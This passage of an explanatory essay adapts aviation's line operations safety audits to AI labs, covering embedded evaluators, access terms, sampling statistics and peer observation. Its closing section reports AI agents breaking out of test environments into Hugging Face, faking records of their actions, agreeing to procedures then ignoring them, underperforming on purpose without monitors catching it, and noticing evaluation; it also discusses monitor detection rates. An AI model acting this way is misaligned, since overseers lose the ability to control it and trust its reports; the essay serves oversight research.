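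| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Transluce | 6 weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | METR | – | Alignment and monitoring in a large training run |
| OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Goodfire | – | Models' behaviour during training |

The details of the OpenAI agreements come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo did not say when its work would begin.

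### The terms of access

Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that the METR team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them.

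METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, at least for Apollo. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes access limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much supporting evidence Apollo publishes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued, correctly on the published terms, that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level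 access Altman had promised.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. An airline that chose which crews its observers could watch would probably not choose its most careless ones. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

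Whether staff speak freely also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals may discourage colleagues from speaking either way. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Punishing even one pilot over a LOSA could make other pilots similarly guarded.

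The labs also choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that depends on a lab for access has some reason to avoid upsetting it. Nobody has settled how to pay for this work in the long run. Airlines also pay for their own audits, but the pilots' union co-sponsors them.

### Why these checks do not give a rate

Measuring how well staff follow a procedure requires sampling ordinary work and dividing the number of departures by the number of times the procedure applied. None of these checks appears to have produced such a rate, though a lab may have one internally.

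Some published numbers could be mistaken for the rate at which AI lab staff follow safety procedures. Anthropic's 34 percent is a grade for a document, not the share of steps that its staff carry out. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if all 80 happened as the state alleges, the count doesn't show how often things go wrong. In 8,000 comparable runs of OpenAI's models, 80 incidents would be a rate of 1 percent, and in 800,000 runs it would be 0.01 percent. The incidents are also failures of control over AI systems, and the count doesn't show how many involved a person skipping a required step.

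METR also asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to answer a detailed questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI internally. Their answers included information they had not published. But like a survey of pilots, the questionnaire mostly collects what people know about and are willing to report.

The embedded teams are best placed to fill the gap. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators check whether staff review and escalate alerts properly. They suggest examining logs of past incidents, records of who approved wider permissions for AI agents, and meetings where decisions may differ from the written process. They also warn that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when evaluators are present, much as pilots may fly more carefully in front of an observer.

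Most of the work agreed so far concerns models and monitoring software. METR's ongoing assessment at Anthropic is the most likely exception, because it also covers the company's practices. But even in that assessment, evaluators looking for the most serious weaknesses will search where they expect to find them. That is a sensible way to prevent a disaster, but it cannot show how common departures from procedure are in ordinary work, which a LOSA-style audit would measure.

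## Designing a comparable audit for an AI lab

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a LOSA at an AI lab. People who have looked to aviation for ideas have mostly borrowed other parts of its safety system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends incident reporting modelled on the American Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports without assigning fault. It also recommends independent assessors who publish their findings, but it doesn't suggest observing ordinary work.

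Two earlier papers overlap with parts of this design. The internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) draw on aerospace checklists and on traceability, the linking of each part of a system to the requirement behind it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes audits that avoid punishment and cover every level of an organisation. It includes a warning that behaviour may change when people expect an audit, the problem the non-jeopardy guarantee addresses.

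The design below is therefore a sketch that applies the airlines' method to work labs are known to do, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

Such an audit would supply evidence that Barkett and colleagues lack. They argue that AI labs are drifting as NASA did before the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when each safe flight made the next risky one easier to approve. But they concede that the signs they cite, such as resignations and revised safety policies, would also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Repeatedly measuring how often staff depart from procedure in ordinary work would help to distinguish drift from learning.

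### Choosing what to observe

The equivalent of a flight has to be a frequent task with a clear start and end and a written standard. Three kinds of work at a lab could qualify:

- approving a training environment, one of the exercises on which a lab trains a model;
- granting an AI agent or an employee access to a model, a tool or a computer system;
- reviewing an alert from the software that monitors AI agents.

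Human review of monitoring alerts is a promising place to start. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated this stage of its monitoring. Reviewing one alert may take only minutes, so an observer would do better to watch for an hour, as in air traffic control, and count the alerts.

Major releases are too rare for sampling to give a reliable rate of departures from procedure. If a lab released four models in a year and departed from its procedure on one, the rate would be 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 81 percent, too wide to be of much use. Everyone would also know who had approved the release. Reviewers should instead study each release as a case, asking what the framework required, what evidence the decision-makers had and who objected. They could still sample the many smaller tasks within a release,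 such as running each required test.

### Writing the rule before counting departures

A lab has to write down the steps of a task before anyone observes it, because the roundtable deletes any recorded error that it cannot tie to a manual. Each step should be specific enough for an observer to see when a reviewer skips it, such as "The second reviewer opens five sample runs before approving" rather than "Examine the environment carefully." The FAA says that other high-risk jobs can use the threat and error model if experts first analyse the work and list its threats and errors.

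Barkett and colleagues raise the harder problem that organisations can drift towards disaster while following their rules. In one of their cases, the Challenger launch, engineers openly documented the damage to the rocket seals beforehand, and managers accepted it through the official process. An observer who checked only whether people followed that process might have found little wrong. In another, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had replaced formal procedures with informal workarounds, which an observer in the control room could have recorded.

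A lab can reduce this blind spot by counting departures from both the old and the new version of a rule, as an airline can with its approach limits. Barkett and colleagues also propose tracking how companies revise their published policies. Loosening the rules after a competitor's move suggests drift, while changing them after new safety information suggests learning.

### Who speaks for the staff

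Staff at the leading AI labs generally have no union that could co-sponsor an audit. Members of the American armed forces cannot form unions, yet the U.S. Air Force's *Line Operations Safety Audit* is a non-punitive programme in which colleagues observe each other and crews' identities are protected. An audit can therefore run without a union, but staff need some other reason to believe that they won't be punished or identified.

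The people who do the observed task could elect representatives to sign the agreement with management, approve the observers and sit on the roundtable. The representatives would also have the power to stop the audit and destroy its records. The lab could also write its promise not to penalize employees for what observers record into employment contracts, so that an employee could sue if the lab broke it.

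Elected colleagues would still be weaker than a pilots' union, because they depend on the same managers for their jobs. Lab staff may also have more to fear than pilots. Seniority largely determines pay and promotion at many airlines, so a manager's low opinion does less harm to a pilot than to an engineer whose bonus depends on it. At OpenAI, the dismissals of October 2026 would make any such promise harder to believe.

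The FAA advises waiting a year after a major incident. By that standard, OpenAI should not start before the summer of 2027, and a lab with a serious incident every few months would never start. Such a lab probably has to accept less natural behaviour in its first audit and treat the results as a lower bound on how often staff depart from procedure.

### Small teams, anonymity and refusal

Suppose a lab approves 400 training environments a quarter, and eight people handle all the approvals. The lab's software records who approved each one and when. Even if observers leave out names, anyone with access to those records can identify the approver from a form that describes an unusual environment.

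A university or another body outside the lab should therefore hold the forms. It could publish results only for groups of, say, ten or more people, which here would mean combining this team with another. Pooling several quarters would not help if the same eight people did the work throughout. In a team of two, each person could work out the other's results by subtracting their own. If observers found a departure in every approval, readers would know that everyone on the team had departed from procedure. A lab should promise small teams confidentiality but tell them that it can't guarantee anonymity.

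Staff should be able to refuse observation, as pilots can, but in a small team a few refusals would badly damage the data. If two of eight staff refuse and each person handles 50 approvals, observers can see only 300 of the 400. If half of those 300 contain a procedural departure, the share for all 400 could be anywhere from 38 to 63 percent, depending on the 100 unobserved approvals, even before sampling error.

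Colleagues might also notice who refused to be observed. To prevent this, an outside coordinator could make the schedule, keep refusals secret and leave some willing people unobserved, so that nobody could infer a refusal from an observer's absence.

### Who may watch confidential work

Most observers should be staff who do similar work on another team, and one or two should be outsiders. Airlines recruit outsiders from other airlines, but a lab is unlikely to let a rival's employee watch its training work.

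Embedded assessments show how outsiders could see confidential work. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, company-managed devices, limits on taking notes off site and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some American bank examiners must similarly wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than the lab's own staff, who may be free to join one immediately.

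Observers would see less in an AI lab than they do in a cockpit. They could sit beside a reviewer and see whether she opened the sample runs, but not whether she thought about them. They could also see things that go unrecorded, such as a colleague asking her to hurry.

### A worked example

Suppose the procedure for approving a training environment has three steps. The first reviewer checks whether the environment might reward a model for seeking power, the second reviewer opens five sample runs, and one of the reviewers writes down the reason for approving. Six observers each watch ten approvals chosen at random from the quarter's 400. They find at least one departure from the procedure in 30 of the 60.

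The observers have seen 15 percent of all the approvals, which makes the margin of error slightly smaller than the usual formula gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) × √((400 − 60) / (400 − 1)) ≈ 12 percentage points

Therefore, probably between about 153 and 247 of the quarter's 400 approvals departed from procedure. The lab could not tell whether its rate was 40 or 60 percent, but it could rule out a low rate. If some observers are stricter than others (ρ = 0.1), the 60 approvals count as only about 32 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 17 points.

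The 50 percent does not yet tell the lab what to change, because the FAA's rule of thumb applies to a single kind of error. Suppose the 30 approvals contained 36 departures:

| Departure | Approvals, out of 60 | Share | Flawed environment reached training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer opened no sample runs | 24 | 40% | 3 |
| Nobody wrote down a reason | 9 | 15% | 0 |
| First reviewer left out the power-seeking check | 3 | 5% | 2 |

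If second reviewers skip the sample runs 40 percent of the time, the problem is more likely to be the procedure than the reviewers. The observers' narratives might show that each run takes ten minutes to load and that requests arrive in batches just before training starts. The lab could then ask for two runs instead of five, or require them only for riskier environments.

By the same rule, the three skipped power-seeking checks look like a problem with individuals, but the lab should look at this step first because a flawed environment got through in two of the three cases. With only three cases, the true rate of skipping could be from about 1 to 14 percent. The three could also come from one small group of reviewers who skip the check half the time because nobody showed them how to run it.

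### What an undesired state would be

At a lab, an undesired state would be a condition of a model, an agent or a computer system that staff caused and that reduces the safety margin before any harm has happened. The coding could look like this:

| | Approving an environment | Granting an agent access | Reviewing an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Thirty requests arrive the day before training | Another team sends a vague request | The software raises hundreds of false alarms |
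| Error | Second reviewer opens no sample runs | Approver grants more access than the task needs | Reviewer closes the alert without reading the agent's log |
| Undesired state | A model trains on an exercise that rewards cheating | An agent holds passwords it has no use for | An agent that is evading a restriction keeps running |

The misconfigured test machines that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 had live internet access when staff believed they were isolated, which would count as an undesired state. The break-ins that followed at three organisations were incidents.

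The consequences of an error in an AI lab, like those of an aircraft mechanic's error, can take weeks to appear. The body that holds the forms should therefore code each outcome twice, once when the observation ends and again perhaps 30 days later, when it could check whether the environment was flawed and whether a model had trained on it.

A lab could also plant environments with known flaws and see how many its reviewers catch. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic ran a similar test on its automated training monitors, using known cases of models earning rewards without doing the task, and the monitors reliably detected around 90 percent. But planting flaws tests the reviewers, and staff who suspected observers of setting traps would stop trusting them, so a different team should do it at a different time.

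### Candour and outside accountability

LOSA keeps its results out of disciplinary proceedings and, in practice, away from regulators. Charnock and colleagues propose almost the opposite for embedded assessments. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control of them. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board, and if the board failed to act, the gravest would eventually go to a government body.

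The case for openness is stronger at AI labs than at airlines. Regulators inspect airlines and investigators publish reports on their accidents, so an airline's confidential audit adds to existing outside scrutiny. AI labs have much less outside scrutiny, and a confidential audit could replace it. Barkett and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work that the FAA was supposed to oversee. Pilots also share their passengers' danger, while a lab's mistakes may mostly harm people outside it.

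The audit needs candour to measure how people normally work. The National Academies, which advise the American government, write that people will speak openly about mistakes and violations only if they know they will not be punished for unintentional ones. LOSA has to go further and protect deliberate departures too, since these are what people most want to hide. A reviewer who thinks an observer's notes could reach the board, and then the newspapers, will open all five sample runs that day, even if they usually open fewer.

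Besides the risk of fines in California, a court could order a lab to hand over its audit findings. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Their proposed contractual protection from lawsuits covers evaluators but not the staff they watch.

Embedded assessments and LOSA's guarantee conflict less than they seem to, because the assessments aim to hold companies to account and the guarantee protects individuals. A lab could publish its 50 percent figure without naming anybody. But if the figure led to a fine, managers would want to know whose approvals had caused it.

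The better solution is probably to run the two separately, with different people and different terms:

- **Embedded evaluators** would examine safeguards, incidents and rare decisions. They would publish their findings and escalate serious ones.
- **Peer observers** would watch routine tasks. The lab would publish only the rates, the number of observations and refusals, and what it changed as a result.

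Evaluators could check the observers' methods and totals but would not see their forms. The lab could not cite an observer's access to a log or document as a reason to withhold it from evaluators. Otherwise managers could hide a known problem by having the observers record it.

Observers would also need a short list of events that the guarantee does not cover, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, and staff would need to see this list in advance. The stop rule from air traffic control would apply to these events, and the auditors should publish how many observations they dropped because of them.

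If a lab can run only one of the two, it should choose the embedded assessment over the confidential audit. A confidential audit relies on managers who want to know about their problems and intend to fix them, and outsiders cannot yet verify this at any lab.

### System logs as the counterpart of flight data

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists automatic recordings, voluntary reports and LOSA observations as separate data sources. A lab's system logs would be the equivalent of a flight recorder. They could show when each reviewer opened a request, which files she looked at and when she approved it.

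Logs would cover all 400 approvals, so the count of second reviewers who never opened a sample run would have no sampling error. The logs would not show why a reviewer skipped the runs, or whether a reviewer who opened them read anything.

With the logs, the lab could also test whether reviewers behave differently when observed, which airlines can do for only a few kinds of departure from procedure. Suppose second reviewers skipped the sample runs in 40 percent of the 60 observed approvals and, according to the logs, in 55 percent of the other 340. Chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 14 points, so the 15-point gap would be evidence that reviewers took more care when observed. The true rate for all 400 approvals that quarter would be 53 percent, rather than the 40 percent found by observation.

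Logs contain names, so the agreement with staff has to cover the logs too. Otherwise managers could use them to find out what the observers had promised not to reveal.

Auditors should also ask which tasks the logs leave out, as well as how many, because a small gap can contain the riskiest work. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of its internal agents' traffic. Yet one of its monitoring systems did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

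### When AI agents do the work

AI models already do part of this work. Anthropic, for example, has models score training environments for incentives to seek power, and people review those with the highest scores. Auditors who watched only the people would miss any step a model skipped.

A model's own account of its work is poor evidence. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) gave AI models tasks with a prescribed method, such as opening each of fifty files individually without scripts or help from other agents. In the default version, six models departed from the method in all 60 sessions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to the procedure all ten times and then ignored it. The departures were visible in the logs of the models' actions, but nine people who read only the models' text correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

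By the FAA's rule of thumb, a departure in every session suggests that the set-up is the cause. When Shin removed the tools that let models hand off the work, compliance rose from 0 to about 75 percent. Compliance with the requirement to keep an audit trail was already 97 percent, so the models did not ignore every procedure. The study is a single-author preprint, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the shortcuts may have been harmless. It is therefore better evidence of where auditors should look than of how often current models depart from procedure.

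An agent has no career to protect, so it needs no guarantee against punishment, but it may still behave differently when it recognises a test. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent during one stage of training. OpenAI also found that its newer model Astra could deliberately underperform in tests, when prompted to, without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in an experimental model that readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

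Auditors should therefore sample the logs of ordinary work afterwards rather than set up special sessions, so that there is no observer for the agent to notice. But the logs have to come from systems the agent can't alter. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, they estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and they found techniques for faking records of the agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed.

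Intent may be easier to judge in an agent than in a pilot, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. METR found that monitors caught 80 percent of bad behaviour on average when they could read this reasoning and 52 percent when they couldn't. The advantage may not last, because training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 percent of training episodes.

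A lab can easily sample many agent runs, but a thousand runs of one model resemble a thousand flights by the same pilot. The lab could measure that model's habits precisely but might learn little about its successor's, so it would have to repeat the measurement with each new version.

Training an AI agent on an audit's findings raises a similar problem to disciplining pilots for them. If training penalises every departure that auditors detect, the model may learn to follow the procedure, or to depart from it in ways that auditors don't detect. Anthropic says it does not train its models against the monitors it uses during training. A lab should likewise avoid training against its audit records, and respond first by changing the agents' tools, permissions and instructions.
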